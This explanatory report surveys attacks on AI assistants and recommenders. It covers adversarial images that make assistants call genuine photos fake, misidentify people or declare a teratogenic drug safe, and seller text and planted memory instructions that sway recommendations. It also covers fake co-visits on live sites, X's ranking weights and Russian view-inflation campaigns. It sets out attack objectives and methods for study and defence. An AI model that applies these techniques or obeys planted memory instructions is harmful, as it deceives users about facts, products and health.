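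## Can crafted images and text mislead AI assistants that recommend and check facts?

Crafted images and text can mislead AI assistants as well as recommendation feeds. In recent tests, such inputs led commercial assistants to call genuine photographs fake, name the wrong person and recommend the worse of two watches.

An attacker who gets an item into the top ten of a feed still has to compete with nine others. An assistant usually gives one confident answer, so someone who asks ChatGPT which watch to buy, or asks Grok, the assistant on X, whether a picture is real, may never consider alternatives. As with search results, one successful attack can mislead many people, because an assistant gives much the same answer to everyone who asks the same question about the same picture, unless it has stored information about them. But the answer reaches only people who ask or who read the reply in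 a public thread.

### Honest answers about the wrong picture

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call authority laundering. The attacker posts a picture that looks ordinary to people but that an AI assistant perceives as a different picture. The assistant then answers honestly about the wrong picture, and its reputation makes the attacker's falsehood more credible. Training a model to be truthful and to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the model is already doing both.

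The ETH Zurich team plans each attack by imagining that the attacker can decide exactly what the assistant sees. The attacker chooses one picture for people and another for the model, such that an honest answer about the second is the desired lie about the first. To approximate this, the attacker alters the first picture with the gradient method used on recommenders:

maximize over x the sum of cos( f(x), f(target) ) over encoders f, with every pixel of x within ε of the original

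Here x is the altered picture, f is a public image encoder, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The attack is almost the same as the one that made a seller's shoes resemble bestselling jeans, but it uses several encoders at once. A pattern that works on all of them is more likely to also work on a model the attacker can't inspect.

The researchers used several versions of CLIP, which is trained on captioned pictures. CLIP places images and words in the same embedding space, so the target can be a phrase such as "fake news" instead of a picture. The researchers ran 15,000 steps and usually let each pixel change by at most 8.

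An attack that started from random noise, with the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking" as its target, produced a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. The patterns seem to contain some of the target's content, which would explain why they transfer between models. It also means an attentive viewer can sometimes see them.

### Real photographs called fake, and people misidentified

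Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to match "fake news". They asked six models five times each whether the pictures were authentic. In a separate test, they altered a photograph of each of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine, which made 90 pictures, and asked who was in them.

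| Model | Called the altered historical photo fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

Dashes mark models that refuse to identify people from pictures. The Gemini results for the historical photographs come from Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, and those for the faces come from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

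The percentages for the historical photographs come from only 40 answers per model. Claude called a real event fake in 15 of them and Grok in 39. The table has no rates for the unaltered photographs, so we can't tell how often the models would have doubted the originals. But some of these events are among the most famous in history, and a model that recognised the picture would have had good reason to call it real.

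Hiding someone's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Attacks worked better when both people were the same gender, though ten faces are too few to establish much.

Pictures of medicines produced more dangerous errors. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of six models then declared it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. In the reverse attack, Grok warned that Tylenol, a common painkiller, could cause severe birth defects when its picture was altered to resemble Roaccutane. Both attacks needed a limit of 32 on the change to each pixel, instead of 8, because the models could read the names on the packaging.

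Text also partly protected news stories. The researchers altered a screenshot of an article about a South Korean actor's death so that it resembled a picture of Musk. Five of the six models named Musk as the subject in every attempt, although the headline named the actor. But when the researchers altered only the photograph in a news story, the attack failed on every model. It also failed when the question directed the model to the text, for example by asking what the article said about the person.

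Web search doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. An altered picture of Donald Trump led Google's reverse image search to return results about Musk, so an assistant that checks a face this way could find support for its error.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that similar alterations can get pictures past content filters.

### Making a cheap watch look like a Rolex

For product advice, the researchers showed the models a $440 Casio G-Shock and a $50 watch, and all of them recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to resemble a Rolex, all of them switched to the cheaper watch. The researchers also altered a picture of an Apple Watch to resemble a toy made of candy, and most or all of the models (the paper reports both) switched to a Samsung watch. Changing each pixel by at most 4 was enough for this, though that limit had almost never been enough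 to make a model name a chosen person.

They also tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in assistant. They took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch", replaced one product's photo with a candy watch altered to resemble an Apple Watch, and asked the assistant for a recommendation. It chose the candy watch and described it as "more premium" than the others. To do this with a real listing, a seller would also have to get the altered picture through Amazon's image processing and into the search results.

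These are individual demonstrations with pictures the researchers chose by hand, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed against products in general. Zhang and colleagues call their measured rates lower bounds because a real attacker could test many versions and publish only one that worked. That is fair for an attacker who is free to choose the picture, but someone who must discredit a particular photograph has fewer options.

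### What the attacker can't make an assistant say

An attacker who controls a picture but not the user's question can't make a model with live information assert whatever the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants Grok to announce that Elon Musk has died. If a user asks "who died today?", no picture makes "Elon Musk" an honest answer, because Grok can look up current news and finds no such report. This limit holds even for the imaginary attacker with complete control over what the model sees, so better image alterations can't remove it.

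An attacker who chooses the question can make an AI assistant appear to confirm a false story. The attacker takes a picture of a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died, alters it so that Grok sees a photograph of Elon Musk, and posts it on X with the question "who is it?" Grok answers "Elon Musk". It has only identified a face, but people who find the exchange will see the headline and the reply together and read the answer as confirmation of the death.

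The wording of the question also affects how well the attack stays hidden. When the researchers asked for a single sentence about the altered Tylenol picture, Grok gave only the false warning, but when they asked an open-ended question, it gave a long answer that mentioned Roaccutane, which would alert a careful reader. A user who asks a follow-up question may therefore uncover the attack by accident.

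Some attacks don't require control of the question, because anyone who doubts a photograph is likely to ask whether it is real. But the attack affects only the altered copy. A person who gives the assistant an unaltered copy from a news agency's website should get the normal answer, so an attacker would have to make the altered copy the one that most people see.

### Tests on newer models

AI companies have since released newer versions of several of these models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in August 2026 with a stronger attack. It matches parts of the target picture as well as the whole, and allows changes of up to 16 per pixel, twice Zhang and colleagues' usual limit. The researchers altered 1,000 pictures and asked each model to describe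 them in 25 words or fewer. They counted an attack as successful if another model judged the description similar enough to that of the target picture.

The attack succeeded on 56% of pictures with GPT-5.6 Luna, 60% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 61% with GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 70% with the slightly older GPT-5.5. The success rate fell from 82% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 76% with Claude Opus 5, but rose from 78% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

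*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a different attack and also found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers uploaded altered pictures through the ordinary browser versions of commercial assistants, and three assistants described a panda as a dog. These tests show that newer models still misperceive altered pictures. Neither study repeated the questions about historical events, medicines or watches, so they don't show how often the newer models would give a false verdict.

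The altered pictures also still worked after some processing. In a smaller test on six models, JPEG compression lowered Jia and colleagues' success rate only from 86% to 80%, whereas the altered video covers had lost nearly all their effect in a simulated upload. The simulated upload was harsher than the compression, and Jia and colleagues had crafted their pictures to work under varying brightness and colour.

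### Text written for the assistant

An assistant that recommends products often retrieves several web pages and bases its answer on them. Sellers write many of these pages, so they can add text meant for the assistant.

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, tested an early attack on the language model Llama-2 using ten invented coffee machines. They added a string of tokens to one machine's description, then repeatedly replaced single tokens, using gradients to find changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer with that machine. The resulting string was mostly gibberish. Before the attack, the model almost never mentioned the target machine, which cost $199, when a user asked for an affordable one. After 100 rounds of replacement, it was the top recommendation.

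The string worked less well when the researchers shuffled the order in which the model read the products. It improved the target's rank in about 40% of 200 trials and left the rank unchanged in nearly all the others. The string was more reliable when the researchers shuffled the products while crafting it.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later compared 15 methods, including this one, under the same conditions. Sellers call the practice generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization. The gradient-based strings were the weakest, because the attacker didn't know the exact instructions that the platform gave its model. They moved an item up by less than a third of a place on average in a list of ten. The best ordinary rewrites, which made changes such as adding statistics or quotations, gained 0.7 to 1.1 places without access to the model. A method that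 repeatedly queried the deployed system gained the most. The models tested were small or older ones, and the researchers could run Kumar and Lakkaraju's method on only 30 items.

Sellers can get their products recommended much more often by lying. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 600 shopping cases, each with a user's request, a shortlist of products and the pages an assistant had found about them. They picked products that weren't the best match and rewrote one seller-controlled page for each. A misleading rewrite might hide that a feature the user needed came only with an expensive plan. The table shows how often the product appeared in the assistant's top three after a truthful rewrite and after a misleading one in the same format.

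| Model | Truthful page | Misleading page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% |

When Gemma's answers recognised the product's flaw, the product still entered the top three 59% of the time, compared with 93% when they missed it. The researchers wrote each page around the weakness that mattered for that user's request, and the assistant always received the page. A real seller might lack both advantages. They could guess common requirements but would still have to get the page retrieved.

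Wen and colleagues also use the phrase "authority laundering", but they apply it to a seller's page that poses as an independent buyer's guide. In *SCI-Defense* (2026), another test of persuasive product text, the promoted item reached the top three in 57% of attacks, compared with 17% of queries without an attack.

All of this is closer to advertising than to politics. Nimase and colleagues included news articles and debate texts, but their main results are averages that also cover books, shops and games.

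### Planting a preference in the assistant's memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users and apply them in later conversations. An attacker who inserts a single false preference into this memory can influence many answers.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence AI assistants through links on their websites. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, but it can also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and some of the buttons came from free tools that promised better visibility in AI answers.

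Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants changed their recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. The report's examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, an assistant that has stored a news outlet as the most reliable keeps summarising the day's events from that outlet alone, while its user believes the summary is balanced. This example shows most clearly how planted memories could influence public opinion, but none of the attempts Microsoft quotes involved politics.

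Laboratory tests suggest that a planted preference can have a large effect once an assistant has stored it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave two models questions where the right choice depends on the user's own values. The models chose for the user without mentioning the trade-off in 80% to 95% of answers when their memory held a planted preference, and in none when it was neutral. A reader can check a false statement against another source, but has no obvious reason to look for a warning the assistant left out.

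The effect is probably smaller for people who already use their assistant a lot. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), after researchers filled the assistants' memories with ordinary conversations, planted memories still worked, but less well, because they had to compete with the other entries when an assistant searched its memory.

### Effects on users

These experiments measured the assistants' answers, but not whether people believed the false verdicts, bought the promoted products or repeated the claims to others. Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that an attack can succeed even if it fools only some users, but whether it matters for public opinion depends on what share of users it fools.

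People also sometimes have information that the assistant lacks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Grok praised the "Air Jordan styling" of worn-out, unbranded shoes, a mistake that anyone looking at the shoes could spot. In another, it confirmed that a deadly death cap was safe to eat because the altered picture resembled an edible oyster mushroom, and a user unfamiliar with the mushroom couldn't have caught the error by looking. Altered pictures are therefore likely to be most persuasive on subjects that users can't judge for themselves, which are also the subjects on which they most need the assistant.

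## Do these attacks work on live platforms?

Simple attacks have worked on live platforms. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017, *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*) got chosen items onto the "people also viewed" lists of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and knocked others off, using one computer and scripts that opened web pages. The earlier experiments on feeds and shops tested altered photographs, reworded titles and optimized fake profiles only against models running on stored data. On a live service, these attacks would also have to get past filters against fake accounts and work against a ranking model that no outsider can fully see.

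### Fake visits on five websites

The co-view example earlier gave the number of fake co-visits (visits to both pages) needed to get a target onto one page's list. An attacker with a limited number must also choose the pages, and Yang, Gong and Cai treated that choice as a budget problem:

maximize the total views of the pages whose lists show the target, subject to m₁ + m₂ + … ≤ M

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers of fake co-visits made for each page, and M is the number the attacker can make in total. Suppose M is 400. If a page with 5,000 views needs all 400, while four pages with 2,000 views each need 100 apiece, the attacker should choose the four smaller pages, which have 8,000 views between them. In a simulation with 100,000 items, this method beat starting with the most popular pages. An attacker who could see only the lists, and had to guess how popular each page was, still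 gained almost a third as much exposure as one who knew every co-visit count.

For the live test, the team picked 40 random items on each site, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating the numbers the sites kept hidden, then three weeks attacking. Every 12 hours, they checked the recommendation lists and gave up on pages where the attack kept failing. They made 2,400 fake co-visits per 12 hours on YouTube and eBay and 3,000 on Amazon and Yelp, or roughly 100,000 to 126,000 per site in total. They used a VPN service, which cost about $10 a month, to disguise where the visits came from.

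The attack did best on YouTube, where view counts are public. After three weeks, the average promoted video appeared on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which had over 600,000 views between them. That total counts views the other videos had already collected, and only people who opened one of them afterwards could see the promoted video beside it. The team did not measure how many people did, but if each of the 200 videos drew five more viewers a day, at most 1,000 people a day would have had the promoted video on their screens, and only some of them would have clicked.

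Demoting a video took more fake visits, because the attacker had to lift several other videos above it. The team also tried to influence YouTube's personal recommendations, using 25 of their own accounts as victims to avoid affecting real users. They made fake co-visits between a chosen video and videos that the victims had publicly liked or subscribed to. As they added more fake co-visits, the chosen video appeared in more victims' top ten recommendations.

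Results on the other sites were weaker:

- On eBay, which hides view counts, the team wasted many visits on pages where the attack failed. The site also gave much more weight to registered users, so they had to open accounts.
- On Yelp, the average target got onto the lists of more than 20 restaurants. Some listed restaurants never moved, and the team suspected that these had paid for their places.
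- On LinkedIn, the average target appeared on about 15 more lists.
- On Amazon, the lists based on views existed only for products that sold slowly. When sales picked up, Amazon replaced the list with one based on purchases, which are much more expensive to fake. The team left the affected pages out of their results, so their success rate for Amazon applies only to pages that kept the old kind of list.

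On all the sites, the lists took one to two days to reflect the fake visits. That delay hardly matters for a restaurant, but it would be too long for most news stories.

The attacks promoted and demoted real people's items, and real visitors saw the altered lists. Yang, Gong and Cai kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies, and their university did not require an ethics review. They knew of no way to get such results without affecting the live systems. Testing whether the attack could shift opinions would need political content and more visitors, and would be much harder to justify.

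The experiment is also nine years old. By then, YouTube had described a newer recommender based on deep learning, and Yang, Gong and Cai wrote that they didn't know whether their attack would work on it. They also describe an older attack, from 2013, in which Xing and colleagues succeeded on YouTube, Amazon and Google search using the cross-site request forgery described earlier.

### Copying a live recommender

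An attacker can also train a surrogate on a live site's recommendations. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Reverse Attack* (2021) with Airbnb, Amazon, the Chinese music service NetEase and the film site MovieLens. They visited each site as ordinary users would, at no more than four requests a minute, and recorded which items it recommended together. They then trained the surrogate to give those items similar embeddings.

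The surrogate reproduced 97% of Airbnb's top-ten recommendations for Manhattan and 74% of Amazon's, but it was tested on items from the same samples it was trained on. The Manhattan test used all 5,000 items in the sample, so the 97% largely reflects memorization of the training lists. The Amazon sample covered about 0.014% of the catalogue.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues presented their attack as practical for real websites, but for ethical reasons they injected fake users only into stored datasets. On one set of 20 million film ratings, adding fake users equal to 0.1% of the real ones gave a group of target items 4.4% of all top-ten places, compared with 1.3% for an attack with randomly chosen filler items. With fake users at 5%, the shares were 38.5% and 8.8%. The live part of the study supports the claim that outsiders can learn a good deal about a site's recommendations by watching them,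 but it doesn't show that a live site would accept the fake users or that its real model would react to them as the researchers' models did.

### How X scores a post

X has published much of its ranking code. Twitter, as it was then called, released the first version in March 2023, and X followed with a large update in September 2025 and a rewritten system in January 2026. X says that the new version uses a model based on Grok to predict how each viewer will react to a post, then combines the predictions into one score:

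S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight that X gives to that reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. A blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, reports that the model now predicts about sixty reactions and that a like still has a weight of 0.5. A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like in 2023 and now counts 10 times as much.

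The table shows how this affects an attacker who edits a post so that the model predicts more replies. The posts are invented, and the scores include only replies and likes.

| Post | Predicted reply | Predicted like | Score, 2023 weights | Score, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| A, after the edit | 2% | 6% | 0.300 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.2% | 30% | 0.177 | 0.160 |

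The edit lifts post A above post B under the 2023 weights but not under the 2026 weights, although it changes the prediction by the same amount. An attack built around replies would have lost much of its value when X changed one weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often adjust such weights, and that Twitter had already changed its published ones once soon after releasing them.

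The weights multiply the predicted probability of each kind of engagement, not the engagement counts. If a post has 1,000 replies and the model predicts a 1% chance that a particular viewer will reply, the reply term under the 2023 weights is 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.135, and the 1,000 replies aren't in the sum. Another 1,000 replies from fake accounts would raise the score only if they changed the model's prediction for real viewers, which they might, because the 2023 model used a post's engagement history as an input. But if they moved the prediction from 1% to 1.1%, they would add only 0.0135 to the score. The advice that "a reply is worth 27 likes" is therefore misleading for anyone thinking of buying replies.

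An attacker also doesn't have to aim at replies, because in a weighted sum a high value for one kind of engagement can make up for a low value for another. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, and argue that it helps misinformation, which draws relatively more quick reactions and fewer replies. In their data on tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sources and 46.4% of the engagement with posts that linked to high-credibility sources. When they rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated several sets of weights, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. This is a simulation, but it suggests that an attacker could respond to new weights by aiming at a different reaction.

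Some predictions lower a post's score. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the 2023 formula weighted negative feedback heavily, such as a viewer marking a post as "not interested". A post written to provoke angry replies could therefore gain less if the model also predicted that people would dismiss it.

### What X's public code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the September 2025 version of X's code, about 615,000 lines, to see how much of the ranking an outsider could reconstruct. They started from the finished "For You" feed and traced each decision back through the code until they either found its origin or reached something that X had not published. They found 13 missing parts:

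| Missing part | What outsiders can't tell |
|---|---|
| The two ranking models (2 parts) | How the system predicts reactions, and how much a paid checkmark counts |
| The source of the scores for shared interests, and the settings for account reputation (2) | How much either one affects a post's position |
| Grok's instructions, label definitions and topic codes (3) | Why Grok labels a post as spam or low quality |
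| The list of "evergreen" posts and the index of evergreen videos (2) | How X picks content for extra ways into the feed |
| The source of the gold, grey and older verification marks (1) | How accounts get them |
| The system behind the video carousel (1) | How X chooses and ranks those videos |
| The live values of 30 ranking weights (1) | Which reactions X rewards |
| The on/off switches (1) | Which parts of the code are running |

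The weights X has since published are for the newer system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not study. Even complete code would leave some doubt, because outsiders can't confirm that X runs it.

The missing models matter most to an attacker who wants to use gradients. If x is something that the attacker can change, the chain rule gives

∂S/∂x = w₁ · ∂p₁/∂x + w₂ · ∂p₂/∂x + … + wₙ · ∂pₙ/∂x

The published weights supply the w's, but the rest depends on the prediction model. Someone who has read the 2025 code still can't compute which direction to change a post in, and would need a surrogate model or trial and error.

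Many attackers can rely on trial and error because they only need to know which version of a post does better. Auditors have to show why, for instance whether Grok's spam label is applied more often to one political side. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that in August 2026 X also announced a feature that lets users see whether its ranking systems have affected their account or posts. Honest users might learn from it why their reach has dropped, but spammers could use it to test accounts.

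When X turns on the Grok labels, they include one for political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published code that contradicts this. So a tool like ContentFuzz, which rewrites posts so that software misreads their stance, wouldn't change a post's score in this version of X by changing that label. The code does let X log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it shows each viewer, and Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell what happens to those logs.

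The code can also mislead people who read it looking for ways to gain reach. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of authors with the paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 version, these boosts are either gone or in sections the feed no longer uses. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 settings that only such abandoned code refers to. The checkmark is still one of the ranking model's inputs, but nobody outside X knows whether it raises the score, or by how much.

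Other rules are visible and would limit most attacks. Before scoring posts, the feed drops any that are older than 48 hours. With the default settings, it also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an author the viewer doesn't follow keeps 56% of its score. New fake accounts have few real followers, so their posts would usually get the first penalty.

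### Identical posts, unequal exposure

On the social network Bluesky, anyone can create a custom feed that ranks posts by its own method. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 such feeds about every ten minutes between February and April 2026. To see how much a post's ranking depends on its author, they looked for posts with identical text written by different authors within two hours of each other. Most of these posts were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags and greetings.

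They found 64,853 sets of matching posts in 250 of the feeds. In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten while another was missing from the list.

The author's history on the feed helped predict which copy did better. Wang and Singhal measured exposure by giving a post in position r a score of 1/r, so a post in tenth place scores 0.1. Posts outside the top 50 score zero. Authors whose posts had not appeared on the feed before, as far as the records went back, scored 0.061 lower for the same text, which is roughly the value of 16th place. When a new author competed with one who had appeared before, the new author's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. New authors with more followers than their rivals still lost 74% of the comparisons. The researchers found no detectable association between the gap and any of the 304 other features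 they tested, such as whether a post had an image.

The study can't show that an author's history causes the difference, because Wang and Singhal don't know how most of the feeds work. A feed that accepts posts only from a list of approved accounts would produce the same pattern. The study also doesn't measure the effect of wording, because it compares only posts with identical text. It does show that the right text isn't enough to get a post onto these feeds. An attacker who posted the perfect wording from a hundred new accounts might reach fewer people than one established account posting the same message, and so would have a reason to buy or take over older accounts.

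### Do real attackers need gradients?

The study of phishing pages mentioned at the start comes from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues (2023). They argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security teams therefore give little priority to the sophisticated attacks that fill the research literature. Attackers want money or influence, so they will choose the cheapest method that works. Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers to state what an attack would cost and what the attacker would gain, as well as whether it is possible.

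The evidence from recommenders mostly fits this argument. Yang, Gong and Cai used some arithmetic to choose their pages, then carried out the attack with a script that opened them. On Twitter in 2023, anyone could double their posts' ranking score among people who didn't follow them by paying for a checkmark. To get the same boost by editing a post, an attacker would have had to double the weighted sum of the model's predictions for each viewer, without access to the model. On video covers, visible captions survived a simulated upload far better than hidden pixel patterns.

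One weakness of the argument is that clumsy attacks are easier to find. The sample contained only phishing pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector into a confident "safe" rating. Some attackers could be computing gradients without anyone noticing, although this is not evidence that they do.

Attacks have also required fewer resources since 2023, at least in the laboratory, where Mao and colleagues promoted items with far fewer fake accounts than earlier attacks had needed. The other resources an attacker would need, such as those for escaping detection, remain unknown.

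AI assistants are the strongest counterexample, since researchers misled them with pictures altered using gradients. The attacker needs no fake accounts and makes each picture only once. Gradients may therefore already be worth the trouble for misleading an assistant, even if they aren't for ranking higher in a feed.

Even if the title's claim is true, it isn't necessarily reassuring, because attacks that replace gradients with a language model's rewrites take few resources and little expertise, although they still need feedback from the recommender. The most useful test would compare a simple attack and an optimized one with the same budget on the same live service. Yang, Gong and Cai compared the two only in simulation.

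## What do real manipulation campaigns do, and how much reach do they get?

Real manipulation campaigns mostly use fake accounts, paid posters and imitations of trusted news outlets. Their view counts often overstate how many people they reached. A few campaigns probably did reach very large audiences, with help from paid influencers, a famous account or the platform's own recommender. The published investigations of the campaigns below report no inputs crafted with gradients.

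### What €252 buys

Anyone can buy fake engagement. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts report the latest of a series of tests that the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run since 2019. Between September and November 2025, the team opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts with no political content and bought engagement for them from ten commercial sellers. For €252, they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and they identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this activity. (The report also gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, so the exact price is uncertain.)

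The team measured how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and how many of the fake accounts the platforms had removed after five weeks.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
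| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

TikTok has two figures because the report's text and its table disagree.

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This average weights each platform equally, and it falls to 43% without VKontakte, a Russian network. Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but kept most of their engagement, and Bluesky deleted more than half and kept all of it. If a recommender still counts those likes, banning the accounts doesn't undo the manipulation.

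A news post also usually loses its audience in far less than four weeks. The sellers delivered about 76.5% of the engagement within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024 but still before most of the removals. Five days after the team reported a sample of the accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of it.

The experiment measured how much fake engagement the sellers delivered and how much of it the platforms removed. It did not measure whether the posts then appeared in more real people's feeds, so it doesn't show that €252 buys a better ranking. The view counts can't be used to check this because the team also bought views. Researchers could test it by publishing matched pairs of posts, buying only likes and comments for a randomly chosen post in each pair, and comparing the views. Any extra views beyond those the fake accounts could have produced would probably come from the recommender.

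The advertising test came closer to reaching real people. The researchers launched advertisements through fake accounts they had bought, spent €130 and received 206,234 views and 200 likes. They did not buy these views from sellers of fake engagement, and expected them to come from ordinary users. But the reach came from the platform's advertising system, which shows posts because someone has paid for them.

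The accounts that sellers use also promoted other customers' content, most of it cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material. Some was political, including posts critical of President Biden on X, accounts critical of Donald Trump on Bluesky, and videos praising China's armed forces on several platforms. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced $265,261 in payments to one seller, probably based in Russia, between September 2023 and October 2025. The seller's activity was very high in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards. This pattern is consistent with demand from political customers, but the payments don't show what the customers bought.

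### 155,300 views and two likes

In September 2026, a Russian operation that researchers call Matryoshka began posting fake news videos on X about the US midterm elections. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* describes early clips that carried CNN's logo and showed film stars appearing to call Democrats criminals. Others imitated ABC News and CBS News. According to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*, Bloomberg analysed 130 of the network's videos and fabricated newspaper pages. One video, which falsely accused Senator Amy Klobuchar of taking $72 million in suspicious donations, had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts.

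Those numbers make it very unlikely that 155,300 people saw the video. The advertisements in the NATO experiment drew about one like per 1,000 views. At that rate, 155,300 real views should have produced about 150 likes. The calculation can also go the other way:

real views ≈ likes ÷ (likes per real view) = 2 ÷ 0.001 = 2,000

With only two likes, chance alone could put the true number of views anywhere between about 250 and 7,500. The like rate adds more uncertainty because it came from unrelated advertisements on five platforms. If only one viewer in 10,000 liked a political fake, two likes would imply about 20,000 real views, still far below the displayed count. If the two likes are also fake, hardly anybody may have seen the video.

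The timing of the views points the same way. Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group that tracks Russian bots, found that views of such posts could climb to 200,000 within an hour and then abruptly stop. Views normally tail off gradually when a post spreads from person to person, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University says in Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin* that sudden drops are unusual. Mother Jones (2026) also traced one of the fakes, which used its logo and showed its editor, to an account with no followers and no earlier posts, yet X showed 155,000 views within a day.

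At the price in the NATO experiment, 156,000 fake views on X cost €10, so the views on the Klobuchar video could have cost about that much. No one has shown that the operators bought their views from such a seller, but at that price a six-figure view count alone is almost no evidence of a real audience.

The operators may have bought views to make the videos look popular to people who came across them, or to impress whoever was paying for the campaign. Buying views seems an unlikely way to raise a post's ranking on X, and might even lower it. X ranks posts by predicted reactions, and a post that 155,300 accounts have apparently seen but almost none have liked looks unappealing.

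X suspended 80% of the accounts that Bloomberg had linked to the campaign and removed ten more after Bloomberg contacted it, but new accounts kept replacing them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified about 300 accounts in an earlier wave, in the second quarter of 2025, and judged that the operation was losing impact, according to Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation “Matryoshka” is losing impact on social media*.

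Accounts with large followings can also spread a fake. In February 2025, a Russian ring circulated a video in the style of E! News that falsely claimed the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. According to City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025), an X account with more than 700,000 followers posted the video, Elon Musk reposted it to his 220 million followers, and it got more than 4 million views. Some of those views may have been fake too, but two accounts with such large followings could plausibly have produced 4 million. By contrast, an account with no followers could hardly have got 155,000 views without a strong push from the recommender, which should also have produced more than a handful of likes.

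### Romania's annulled election

The best-known claim that manipulation of a recommender changed an election concerns Romania. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent with pro-Russian views, won the first round of the presidential election with 2,120,401 votes, or 22.94%. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, after Romanian intelligence reported a campaign on TikTok. BFMI's *Tackling ‘TikTokcracy’ in the Balkans* reconstructs how it worked:

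1. Somebody created more than 25,000 TikTok accounts between 2016 and 2023, most of them in the last two years of that period, and left most of them idle.
2. From June 2024, a channel on the messaging app Telegram and others like it gave volunteers ready-made videos, with instructions on how to edit and personalise them before posting.
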